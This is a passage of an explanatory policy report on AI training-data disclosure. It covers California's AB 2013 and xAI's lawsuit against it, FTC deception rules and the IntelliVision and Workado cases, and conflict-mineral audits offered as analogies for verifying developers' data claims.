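The claims about dates are much easier to test. Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, a technical report on the model, for the period in which it collected public data. Johnston opened the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest public release, and found no such period, so Anthropic's statement was false for that model.

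OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. But it released GPT-3 in 2020, and its European summary for GPT-6 Astra dates its crawling from about March 2013. California's law covers only systems released since 2022, so "our systems" might exclude GPT-3, and the European date may, as noted earlier, refer to someone else's crawl. Still, because OpenAI gave years, readers can notice the conflict and ask about it.

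Johnston also suspects that Claude wrote Anthropic's disclosure. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified the whole document as AI-written, and the file's title still begins "[DRAFT] ACP". ACP may stand for "attorney-client privileged", in which case lawyers probably worked on the draft, though Johnston guesses that it is a technical term. The result of an experiment is more worrying than the authorship. Johnston asked Claude to write the vaguest possible policy for an imaginary AI company, and some of its phrases nearly matched Anthropic's. If Claude can write those phrases about a company that doesn't exist, readers can't learn anything about Anthropic's data from them.

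### What a fuller answer could cost

A more detailed summary of training data may invite copyright suits, which can cost a developer far more than the penalties for a summary with too little detail. Johnston notes that Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. California would have to prove 600,000 violations, at the full $2,500 each, to collect that much under the Unfair Competition Law.

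Developers also worry about competitors. According to PPC Land, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argued in a lawsuit against the state that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and that xAI would do the same if the roles were reversed. xAI has its employees sign confidentiality agreements and tells only approved people where it keeps its datasets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

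This argument has some force when the secret is the name of a dataset that anyone could buy. For example, if xAI had found a little-known archive of medical scans, a rival that read about it could contact the seller. A yes-or-no answer on copyright would not help the rival find the archive.

xAI also counts the sizes of its datasets and the types of data among its secrets. Yet in its EU summary for Grok 4.5, xAI (2026) reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and listed types of text such as social media posts and source code. xAI could reply that these are broad totals and that the size of each dataset is still secret. But California also accepts general ranges, so a similar answer might well satisfy its law.

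### A right to ask about one's own work

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who suspects Grok trained on her drawing might learn of a source and a collection period to check. But AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

In February 2025, Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to fill this gap. Under the original version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), if a developer failed to provide the required list of materials or notification, a copyright owner could sue without waiting for the attorney general to act. The owner could claim $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever was greater, plus legal costs. A developer that ignored the owners of 500,000 works would owe $500 million if each work counted as one violation.

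The best argument for such a right is that creators have no good substitute for it. Without item-by-item answers, an author who wants to know whether a developer used her book has to try to get the model to reproduce her text, and this may fail even if the book was used.

The main practical objection is that developers often don't know where the material they scraped originally came from. They have no complete register to check, because a work can be under copyright without being registered. Developers therefore couldn't reliably list every copyrighted work and its owner.

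But the objection is much weaker if the author supplies the text. A developer that has kept its data can search for distinctive sentences from her novel without knowing who owns anything else in the collection. The law would have to define a match and require developers to keep the data, or they could avoid answering by deleting it. Shen and colleagues add that such a service would be costly and could reveal how a developer prepares its data.

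Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California legislators in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training set. He pointed to OpenAI's growing collaboration with copyright holders, such as its contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts may satisfy a large news agency, but they don't help an illustrator whom no developer has approached.

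### xAI goes to court

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three constitutional claims. It argued that the law took its trade secrets, which are a form of property, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. It also argued that the law forced it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague for a developer to know how to comply.

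xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal found that it had not done so on any of the three claims.

The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified its own secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could try again with more detail as the case proceeds, so this part of the ruling shows little about how a well-documented claim would fare.

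Bernal also found the law clear enough at this stage, because a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary". He noted that xAI objected to the undefined word "dataset" but used it throughout its own complaint. He left for later the difficult question of which data the law covers. It requires documentation of data used to "train" a system, but a summary of datasets used in its "development". If the law covers only training data, a developer that used customers' questions only to choose between two versions of a model, as in the earlier example, could leave them out.

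### Three levels of review

xAI's free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. American courts apply different tests to laws that compel speech, and the choice of test often decides the case. The hardest for a state to pass is strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, and few laws survive it. xAI argued for this test on the grounds that California was dictating the content of its speech.

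Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to much commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. Lawyers call this the *Central Hudson* test, after a 1980 case about a state ban on an electric utility's advertising.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. Many ordinary product labels would meet this test.

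Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech, since it gives people information they can use to choose a model. For instance, before relying on a model for medical questions, a buyer might want to know whether its developer used certain medical data. xAI argued that California was really trying to influence the views its models express, and quoted a passage about "implicit and explicit biases" in data. That passage came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and Bernal found nothing in the law itself to suggest such an aim.

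The judge was tempted to apply the lenient test, but he chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside cases about misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that a narrower law could have achieved California's goal. As the law firm Jones Walker stressed, the court had not declared the law constitutional.

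### The appeal and how much detail a state can demand

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In its brief, which Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May, it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". Two months later, California received support from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and argued for the *Zauderer* test. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on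 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

If the judges adopt the lenient test, states will probably be freer to require precise facts. The name of a dataset, the month of a crawl and a count of tokens are all factual, though a developer could still argue that compiling them is unduly burdensome. A state would find it harder to defend a label that required a developer to condemn its own product, such as "trained on stolen books". In 2015 another appeals court rejected a rule that made companies say their products had not been found "conflict free" (discussed in a later section).

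Intermediate scrutiny would be more awkward for California, because the state would have to show that the summaries help consumers. To get the law struck down, xAI could point to other developers' vague summaries, such as OpenAI's five paragraphs, and argue that they tell buyers little. California could reply that OpenAI should have written more, but the more detail the state says its law requires, the stronger xAI's trade-secret claim becomes. If the state instead accepts summaries like OpenAI's, it protects developers' secrets but weakens its case that the law is useful.

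A win for California under either test might not help authors much. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a model. A novelist who asks whether a developer copied her book may not want to use the model. To defend a law that gave her an answer, a state would probably need to rely on her interest in enforcing her copyright, and it is unclear whether the answer would then count as commercial speech.

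## Greenwashing enforcement and the first cases over AI training-data claims

The European and Californian rules require developers to publish some information about their data, while much older law covers whatever companies choose to say about their products. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC has often used this power against greenwashing, in which a seller exaggerates a product's environmental benefits. Misleading claims about training data are similar because buyers can't see how the product was made in either case. More recently, the FTC has brought cases against two AI companies that it alleged had also misdescribed their training data.

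### When a true statement is deceptive

A literally true advertisement can break this law. Under the FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception, a seller's statement, practice or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller actually misled anyone.

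The FTC judges an advertisement by the impression it makes as a whole. If a sentence has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. But the FTC doesn't hold sellers liable for every misreading. It cites a 1963 decision under which a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

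Accurate small print may not make up for a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. But the FTC once accepted a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it.

These rules would give the FTC a good argument against some uses of the invented sentence from the first section, "We do not train on customer data by default". If a developer puts it on a page for the general public but trains on chats from free accounts, a free user could reasonably think that "customer" includes her. The developer couldn't defend itself by pointing to a narrower definition in its terms of service. The argument is weaker if the sentence appears on a slide for corporate lawyers, because the FTC judges a claim by the knowledge of its target audience, and a lawyer who buys software for a bank should probably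 ask what "by default" means. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a safer position because both state the scope of the promise on the same page as the promise.

Materiality is rarely an obstacle when a company makes an express claim, because the FTC presumes that such claims are material. It quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Central Hudson*, the electricity case from the previous section, that a business probably advertises a fact because it believes customers care about it. The FTC also takes customers' preferences as given, so a buyer's preference for an image generator trained only on licensed photographs counts without proof that the generator makes better pictures.

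### Evidence before the claim

The other main rule, from the FTC's policy statement on substantiation (1984), is that a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. A company that guesses correctly has still broken the law, although the FTC will often decline to bring a case if later evidence proves the claim true.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, as in "tests prove", must have at least that much. Companies must also have evidence for any reasonable implication of their words.

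This rule is especially useful against exclusion claims, such as "we used no pirated books." An author who doubts such a claim can't inspect the data, but an FTC investigator can ask what evidence the developer had when it made the claim. A developer that had sampled 10,000 documents out of a billion and found no pirated books would have a poor basis, because, as the first section showed, a sample that small would probably miss them even if the data contained a thousand. A developer that kept no record of its sources would have no basis, even if its data contained no pirated books.

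The rule therefore gives developers a reason to keep records if they want to advertise clean data. A developer with bad data and no records can still gain by staying silent, as in the first section's example, but it can't lawfully advertise its data as clean.

The FTC asks a company for its evidence in a private letter or, if necessary, in a civil investigative demand, a formal order to produce material. It used to send public questions to many companies in an industry at once, but it concluded that this cost a lot and achieved little more than individual cases. It now expects to keep most of these investigations secret until it completes them. If the FTC examines a developer's claim and is satisfied, the public may never hear of it. Buyers then can't distinguish a claim the FTC has investigated and accepted from one it has never investigated.

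### Putting numbers on vague words

Environmental advertising often uses words such as "recyclable" and "degradable", which sellers can interpret loosely. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, explain how the agency thinks reasonable consumers understand these words. The Guides also cover sales between businesses. They aren't binding, so the FTC must still prove in each case that a claim was deceptive, but companies can use them to see in advance what evidence they will need.

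The table gives four of the FTC's readings. The right-hand column adds invented examples of claims about AI that raise a similar question. The Guides don't cover these AI claims.

| Environmental claim | How the FTC reads it | A similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| "50% more recycled content", on a rug that went from 2% to 3% | Technically true, but it probably suggests a significant increase | "50% more licensed data", after the same change |
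| "Degradable", with no qualification | The whole item decomposes within a year of ordinary disposal | "We delete your conversations", with no time limit |
| "Recyclable", with no qualification | At least 60% of consumers or communities where the item is sold have facilities to recycle it | "Authors can opt out", when few authors can use the tool |
| "Recycled content", with no percentage | Everything except minor, incidental parts is recycled | "Trained on licensed data" |

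The one-year and 60 percent thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, since a bag that takes thirteen months to decompose is hardly worse than one that takes eleven. But a fixed threshold lets a manufacturer test its own claim and lets a regulator refute it. Terms used to describe training data, such as "licensed", "publicly available" and "customer data", have no such thresholds.

Under a rule like the one for recycled content in the last row, a developer could make the common claim "trained on licensed data" only if it had licensed practically all of its data. Otherwise, it would have to give the percentage it had licensed. The European form and California's law don't require that figure.

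The FTC also discourages broad claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers read so many benefits into them that a seller is very unlikely to have evidence for every reasonable meaning. "Responsibly sourced data" has the same problem, since one reader may take it to mean that the developer paid the authors and another that it obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers.

The guidance on "free-of" claims is the closest match to exclusion claims about data. A seller may call a product free of a substance despite a trace of it if the amount is no more than a recognised background level, the trace does not cause the harm that consumers associate with the substance, and the seller did not add it on purpose. The FTC's example is insulation labelled "formaldehyde free" that emits less formaldehyde than outdoor air usually contains.

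By analogy, a developer could perhaps say that it used no pirated books even if its web crawl had picked up a few chapters that readers had pasted into forums. It couldn't say so after downloading a pirate library, however small a share of the data, because it would have added those books on purpose. The analogy is weaker on harm, because a trace of formaldehyde may be harmless to everyone in the house, while a forum post containing a novelist's best chapter could matter a great deal to her.

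A truthful "free-of" claim can also be deceptive if the product contains a substitute with similar risks. The FTC gives the hypothetical example of T-shirts bleached without chlorine, in a process that still releases a significant amount of the same harmful by-products as chlorine bleaching. Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully say it didn't train on pirated novels, but train on the output of a model that did. The European form is meant to prevent this evasion.

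The European Union has gone further and banned some claims and labels outright. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 2026, prohibits generic environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans sustainability labels that aren't based on a certification scheme or established by a public authority. Unlike the FTC under the Guides, a regulator doesn't have to show that a banned claim would mislead the average consumer. The ban on generic claims covers only the environment, so it doesn't apply to "responsibly sourced data". The rule on labels also covers social characteristics, so it might cover a developer's self-designed "ethical AI" badge.

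### How three green claims came apart

Manufacturers can turn bamboo into rayon, a fibre whose production requires toxic chemicals and releases hazardous pollutants. American textile rules prescribe the names of fibres, so the FTC didn't have to find out what shoppers understood by "bamboo". It sent warning letters to 78 companies, and the model letter (FTC, 2010) reminded them that they must use the recognised name of a manufactured fibre on labels and in advertising. David Vladeck, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that "Rayon is rayon", even if bamboo had been used to make it.

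Kohl's and Walmart both received the letter, but the government alleged that since 2015 they had advertised rayon products as bamboo and as environmentally friendly, according to the Department of Justice's *Kohl’s and Walmart Agree to Pay $5.5 Million in Combined Penalties*. Kohl's had also advertised the products as made without harmful chemicals. In 2022 Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million.

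The FTC could seek these penalties because it had warned the retailers. The law firm Davis+Gilbert's note *$5.5 Million FTC Settlements for Bamboo Textile and Environmental Benefit Claims* explains that the agency needs an earlier written decision that the conduct is deceptive, and that the company must have known the conduct was unlawful. The FTC had enclosed a summary of such decisions with its letters. The effect of the warnings didn't always last. Bed Bath & Beyond, Nordstrom, J.C. Penney and Backcountry.com later paid civil penalties too, and the FTC suggests that they may have complied at first before the false claims returned.

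Sellers of "bamboo" textiles emphasised the plant and left out the chemical processing that turned it into rayon. The textile rules prevent this by requiring sellers to call the fabric "rayon". No rule prescribes a term for synthetic data from a model trained on pirated books.

The bamboo claims were fairly easy to disprove, because the advertisements were public and the FTC already knew what the fabric was. A false claim about an internal process is harder to detect. DWS, a German fund manager, told investors that it considered environmental and social factors throughout its investment process. Its former head of sustainability publicly disputed this in 2021. American regulators penalised the company in 2023, and German prosecutors did so in 2025, because its practice didn't match the process it had described. An outsider could hardly have discovered this from the funds' holdings, since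 a manager who holds few oil shares may be worried about the climate or may just prefer software companies.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions and turned up the pollution controls. Independent researchers fitted measuring equipment to the cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in the tests. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way if it ran a service that told authors whether their books were in its training data. If it could recognise which questions came from inspectors, it could answer those honestly and lie to everyone else.

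### Millions of faces

The FTC's first case of this kind was against IntelliVision, a California company whose facial recognition software controlled access to home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website. The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and then generated multiple variants of those images.

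Whether the claim was true depended on what counts as a face. If IntelliVision made twenty variants for each person, it had two million images but only 100,000 people's faces. A darkened or tilted copy of a photograph may help software cope with poor lighting or an odd angle, but it doesn't add a new person. IntelliVision also advertised that its software was "Trained on millions of images from across the world", which could have been literally true. The FTC cited that sentence in its complaint along with the others, but it charged the company with falsely claiming, expressly or by implication, to have trained on millions of faces.

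The FTC had outside evidence for its charges about accuracy and bias. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory that publishes comparisons of facial recognition systems. The error rates differed by sex and region of birth. By December 2023 the algorithms weren't among the top 100 on one standard measure, how often a system fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support its claims about accuracy and bias.

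The complaint doesn't give a source for the figure of 100,000 people. It most likely came from IntelliVision's own records, since the FTC can demand documents. A buyer with only the finished software would have found it very hard to count the people in its training data.

IntelliVision settled by agreeing to an order described in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). For 20 years, with certain exceptions, the order bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across different groups of people, or its ability to detect a photograph held up to the camera. The company must have reliable tests before it makes claims about any of these, and must record how many images it used in the tests, how many different people they showed and how it altered them. IntelliVision had blurred the distinction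 between images and people in its advertising, but this duty applies to data for testing the software, and the order doesn't mention claims about training data. If IntelliVision again claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, the FTC could argue that this was an implied claim about accuracy. Otherwise the FTC would have to bring a new case.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) may prove more useful than the order. Ferguson didn't want the FTC to decide what bias is, since people disagree about it on philosophical and political grounds. But because IntelliVision had claimed "zero gender or racial bias" without defining bias, he thought it needed evidence for every reasonable meaning of the word. One such meaning was that the software made errors at the same rate for every group, and the government's tests showed that it didn't.

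Ferguson's reasoning would also apply to words such as "licensed" and "customer". A developer that doesn't clearly define "customer" next to its promise needs evidence for every reasonable reading of the word, rather than for a single definition. Ferguson wrote only for himself, but he relied on the FTC's policies from 1983 and 1984, and he was chairman of the agency by the time of the next case.

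### A detector trained on research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text. Limited use was free, and for about a year unlimited use cost $49 a month. The company advertised 98 percent accuracy and described the tool as "Trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more".

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model came from students in Norway, not Workado. The students built it for an undergraduate thesis and put it on a public website as RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with no blog posts or Wikipedia entries. Workado also advertised that the model could detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but the students hadn't used any of these to generate training examples.

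The students had published their test results too. Workado took its 98 percent accuracy figure from the tests on academic writing, although its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday text. On a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it correctly identified AI-generated text only 53.2 percent of the time.

The FTC's announcement then simplified these figures in a slightly misleading way. It gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53 percent, and an official compared the tool to a coin toss, but 53.2 percent is the share of AI-generated texts that the tool caught. If the 53.2 and 74.5 percent figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-generated texts, the tool classified about 96 percent of the human texts correctly, since 53.2 and 95.8 average 74.5. This makes little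 difference to the case, because Workado had claimed 98 percent, but it would matter to a student who feared a false accusation of cheating. The tool would have wrongly accused about 4 percent of honest students, compared with half for a coin toss.

The evidence about training data was unusually good because Workado's model came from students outside the company who had documented it publicly. Anyone who knew which model Workado used could have compared the students' description with the advertisement. OpenAI and Google train their own models and don't publish their datasets, so the FTC would probably have to get similar facts about them from company files or employees.

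The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* describes the training-data claim in detail, but its only count concerns the 98 percent accuracy claim. The final order, issued in August 2025, likewise covers only claims about how well the company's products detect AI-generated content. Workado must have reliable evidence for such claims and keep the data behind its tests, along with any documents on how it kept training data separate from test data. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

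The FTC also required Workado to email its subscribers and prescribed the text. The email says that the FTC had found no proof for the 98 percent claim, but it doesn't mention blog posts, Wikipedia or research abstracts. A blogger who subscribed because she thought the tool was trained on blog posts wouldn't learn from the email that it wasn't.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC refused, saying the order already required sufficient evidence. Workado can therefore still choose who runs the tests, but it must keep results that contradict its claims and give the FTC records on request.

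Neither company's order imposed a fine. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, the FTC can't obtain monetary penalties for a first violation of Section 5. If the companies break their orders, they risk civil penalties of up to about $50,000 per violation. The FTC also can't use these two cases to warn the rest of the industry and then fine companies that ignore the warning, as it did with bamboo. The statute that allows such fines requires an earlier order "other than a consent order", and both AI cases ended in consent orders. The FTC would first have to win a contested case about the same kind of conduct.

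### Companies that say nothing

IntelliVision could have avoided the charge about faces by not mentioning its training data. Only companies that make a claim need evidence for it, so a cautious lawyer will often advise deleting the claim rather than paying for an audit to support it. The substantiation rule may therefore reduce the number of true claims as well as false ones. Silence may do a developer little harm, because many buyers, like the players in the first section's laboratory game, aren't suspicious enough of it.

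The FTC sometimes treats silence as deception. Its 1983 statement discusses dealers who sell late-model used cars at close to the list price without revealing how earlier drivers used them. Some buyers will assume that a car at that price has had no use that would damage its value, so the dealer's silence can mislead them. But in a case against a company that sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, FTC staff argued that customers would think Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand, and the commissioners dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that customers believed this.

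An AI model sold without information about its training data could resemble either the cars or the crafts. Some subscribers to a writing assistant may assume that the developer paid for the books used to train it, but others will assume that the developer scraped whatever it could find. The FTC would probably need a survey to find out what buyers assume. News about scraping could even weaken the FTC's case over time, because a developer's silence doesn't mislead buyers who already assume that it scraped its data.

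Another possibility is to require every seller to disclose a particular fact. The FTC did this with home insulation, using its separate power over unfair practices. Buyers couldn't compare products because there was no standard way to measure how well they insulated, so the FTC prescribed a test and required sellers to disclose the result, called the R-value, in their advertising. A similar rule for AI could require developers to publish the share of their data under licence, calculated by a fixed method. Developers B and C in the first section's example would then both have to disclose their share, so neither could rely on the other's silence. However, a laboratory would need the developer's files and contracts to check that share, whereas it can check an R-value by buying a roll of insulation and testing it.

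Disclosure laws require developers to say something about their training data, and the FTC could in principle treat a misleading statement as deceptive. An obvious candidate is OpenAI's California statement that it uses data that "may be protected by copyright". A reasonable reader might conclude that OpenAI doesn't know whether it used copyrighted works. If OpenAI does know, the statement could be misleading even though it is literally true. But the FTC presumes that express advertising claims are material partly because companies choose to make them. A developer that made a statement only because California required it could argue that this reasoning doesn't apply, and the FTC might then have to prove that buyers cared about the statement.

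## Conflict-mineral due diligence and the problem of paid auditors

Under the FTC's rules, a company that makes no claim about its supply chain usually has nothing to prove. But Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law mainly about banks, requires companies that use certain metals to look into where those metals came from and publish what they find. This is a duty of due diligence, so a company must inquire and report but doesn't have to guarantee that its supply chain is clean.

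The law covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in products from phones to jewellery. Congress was concerned about mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* reports more than 100 active armed groups in the region, some of which support themselves by selling or taxing minerals.

### From inquiry to audit

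The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, adopted the detailed rule in 2012. As Lumb (2017) describes it, a company must first determine whether any product it makes, or pays someone else to make, contains one of the four minerals. If so, it must conduct a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" into whether the minerals came from Congo or a neighbouring country. In practice, it sends a questionnaire to its suppliers, who send it on to theirs.

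The company reports the outcome each year on a public document called Form SD. If the inquiry gives it no reason to believe that the minerals came from the region, or if they came from scrap, it describes the inquiry briefly and stops there. Otherwise it must investigate the source of the minerals and their chain of custody, the record of every party that held them between the mine and the factory. It then attaches a longer report on what it did and learned.

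The last step is an independent audit of that report. The auditor checks whether the company designed its investigation according to a recognised framework and whether it did what it described. The auditor doesn't check whether the minerals paid for a militia's weapons, so a company that searched properly, found nothing and reported this honestly would pass even if they had.

A lawsuit over a compulsory label is the reason very few companies have to get an audit. The SEC's rule originally required some companies to describe their products as not found to be "DRC conflict free". The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, argued that this violated the First Amendment. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2014, comparing the label to making a company "confess blood on its hands". The court reconsidered the case in 2015 and reached the same result, two to one. The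 majority said the label had nothing to do with advertising, so it refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, which is also at issue in xAI's case against California. The majority also thought that the label was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and that the government hadn't shown it would help anyone in Congo.

The label was unfair to some companies, because it would have applied equally to a manufacturer that knew it was buying from a militia and to one whose suppliers hadn't answered its emails. But it was useful because it stated plainly what a sceptical buyer should conclude when a company can't trace its metal. Without it, companies describe their efforts in their own words, often at great length.

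The rest of the rule survived. After the first ruling, the SEC's staff said a company needed an audit only if it chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". In 2017 the staff also said they wouldn't recommend action against companies that filed the short form without the longer report.

### What the companies found out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews a random sample of the filings each year. GAO's review of the filings from 2023, *Conflict Minerals*, estimates that 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Among companies that went on to the fuller investigation, an estimated 62 percent reported that they couldn't determine the source.

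The figures have barely improved since the rule's early years. GAO (2016) estimated that 67 percent of companies that investigated the source of their minerals couldn't confirm it in their 2015 filings. GAO's estimate for 2022 was 53 percent. The drop from 67 to 53 and the rise to 62 may mean little, since each estimate comes from a sample of about 100 filings, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

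About 97 percent of the companies that investigated in 2015 couldn't determine whether their minerals had financed or benefited armed groups, which was the question that led Congress to pass the law.

Some of this ignorance is real. Gold is especially hard to trace, according to GAO, because it doesn't come mixed with rock that a laboratory could test for its origin, and because smugglers generally take it out of Congo before selling it (International Trade Today, *GAO Report Conflict Minerals Law Hasn't Worked as Intended*, 2024). But the rule also gives companies little reason to look harder. Kavanagh points out that a company that discovers its purchases supported the conflict only has to report this, and faces no sanction for having bought the minerals. The report could still bring bad publicity, which a company can avoid by investigating less and truthfully stating that it could not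 determine the source.

A due-diligence law for training data would probably have the same weakness. The first section showed that a developer with bad data benefits from looking like one that kept no records, and a rule that accepts "we could not determine the origin" would let it do this while complying with the law. Such a rule would work better if that answer became less acceptable over time. A developer might reasonably not know the source of text it scraped in 2019, but it could have kept records of what it collected last year.

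The number of companies that file fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly to 1,017 in 2023. The filings alone don't show how many of the companies that stopped filing had also stopped using the minerals.

### Why auditors go to the smelter

Companies that do trace their metals usually start with smelters and refiners rather than mines. The supply chain includes thousands of small mines, traders and manufacturers, but all newly mined metal has to pass through one of only a few hundred smelters and refiners. The smelter is also the last place where anyone can tell one mine's ore from another's, because no laboratory can separate the sources after the ore has melted together.

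The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry group, runs the main audit programme. Outside auditors visit a smelter, examine its contracts, transport papers and stock records, and compare the weight of material it bought with the weight it sold. Suppose a smelter declares purchases of 100 tonnes of ore concentrate that is 60 percent tin, which contain 60 tonnes of metal. If it sold 70 tonnes of tin and its stocks didn't shrink, at least 10 tonnes came from undeclared purchases. A manufacturer can ask its suppliers which smelters they use and check them against the list of smelters that have passed.

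Unlike most of the checks described so far, this weighing tests for completeness. An auditor can do it without guessing what the smelter is hiding, because all the metal that leaves a smelter must have come from material that entered it. A similar test might work on training data by counting tokens. If a developer's training logs show 15 trillion distinct tokens but its declared sources supply only 12 trillion after filtering, the developer has to explain where the other 3 trillion came from.

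The weights will still balance if the smelter's papers give the wrong mine. Smelters depend on schemes closer to the mines to establish where the ore came from. The best known is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which covers tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbours. GTR's *Conflict minerals due diligence scheme failing in Africa, group warns* explains that the scheme has minerals bagged and tagged at approved sites to show that they didn't come from mines that militias control. Apple, Intel and Tesla are among the companies that use it.

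In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness accused the scheme of laundering the minerals it was meant to keep out. Its report *The ITSCI laundromat* says that in early 2021, officials at Lubuhu, in eastern Congo, tagged around 15 times as much tin ore as the two approved mines nearby had produced. One trader told the group that he had declared minerals as coming from a mine that everybody knew had been inactive for a year. An official at another site said he didn't need to know where minerals came from to tag them. The group's *ITSCI is Unwilling to Address Failures of its Due Diligence Scheme* (2022) estimates that around 90 percent of the tagged minerals in one major mining area, and 80 percent in another, came from illicit sources.

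ITSCI objected to a "lack of balance and evidence" in the report (Burger, 2022, *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*). That November, Global Witness answered that ITSCI had failed to contest its allegations. Outsiders can't easily weigh the interviews, since a trader may have his own reasons to discredit the scheme. The comparison of tonnages is better evidence, because ITSCI could refute it by publishing production figures that match the tags. But it covers only a few sites over three months, so it doesn't show what share of all tagged ore was illicit.

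If Global Witness is right, the tags failed because they recorded what a seller declared, and every later check relied on them. A smelter could keep perfect books, its auditor could confirm them, and a phone maker could cite the audit in its filing without anyone having inspected the mine.

### The smelters of training data

Training data also passes through intermediaries, and the one most like a smelter is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007. Many developers name its archive in their European summaries. The archive is easier to audit than a smelter in one respect, because each page keeps its web address and collection date. The sources therefore stay separate until a developer strips that information out.

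But an intermediary can also be wrong about its own contents. Common Crawl states on its website that it collects "freely available content" and doesn't go behind paywalls, as PPC Land reports in *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Yet its archives hold millions of articles from major news organisations that readers typically have to pay for. Reisner (2025) reported on these paywalled articles in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, a November 2025 investigation for The Atlantic.

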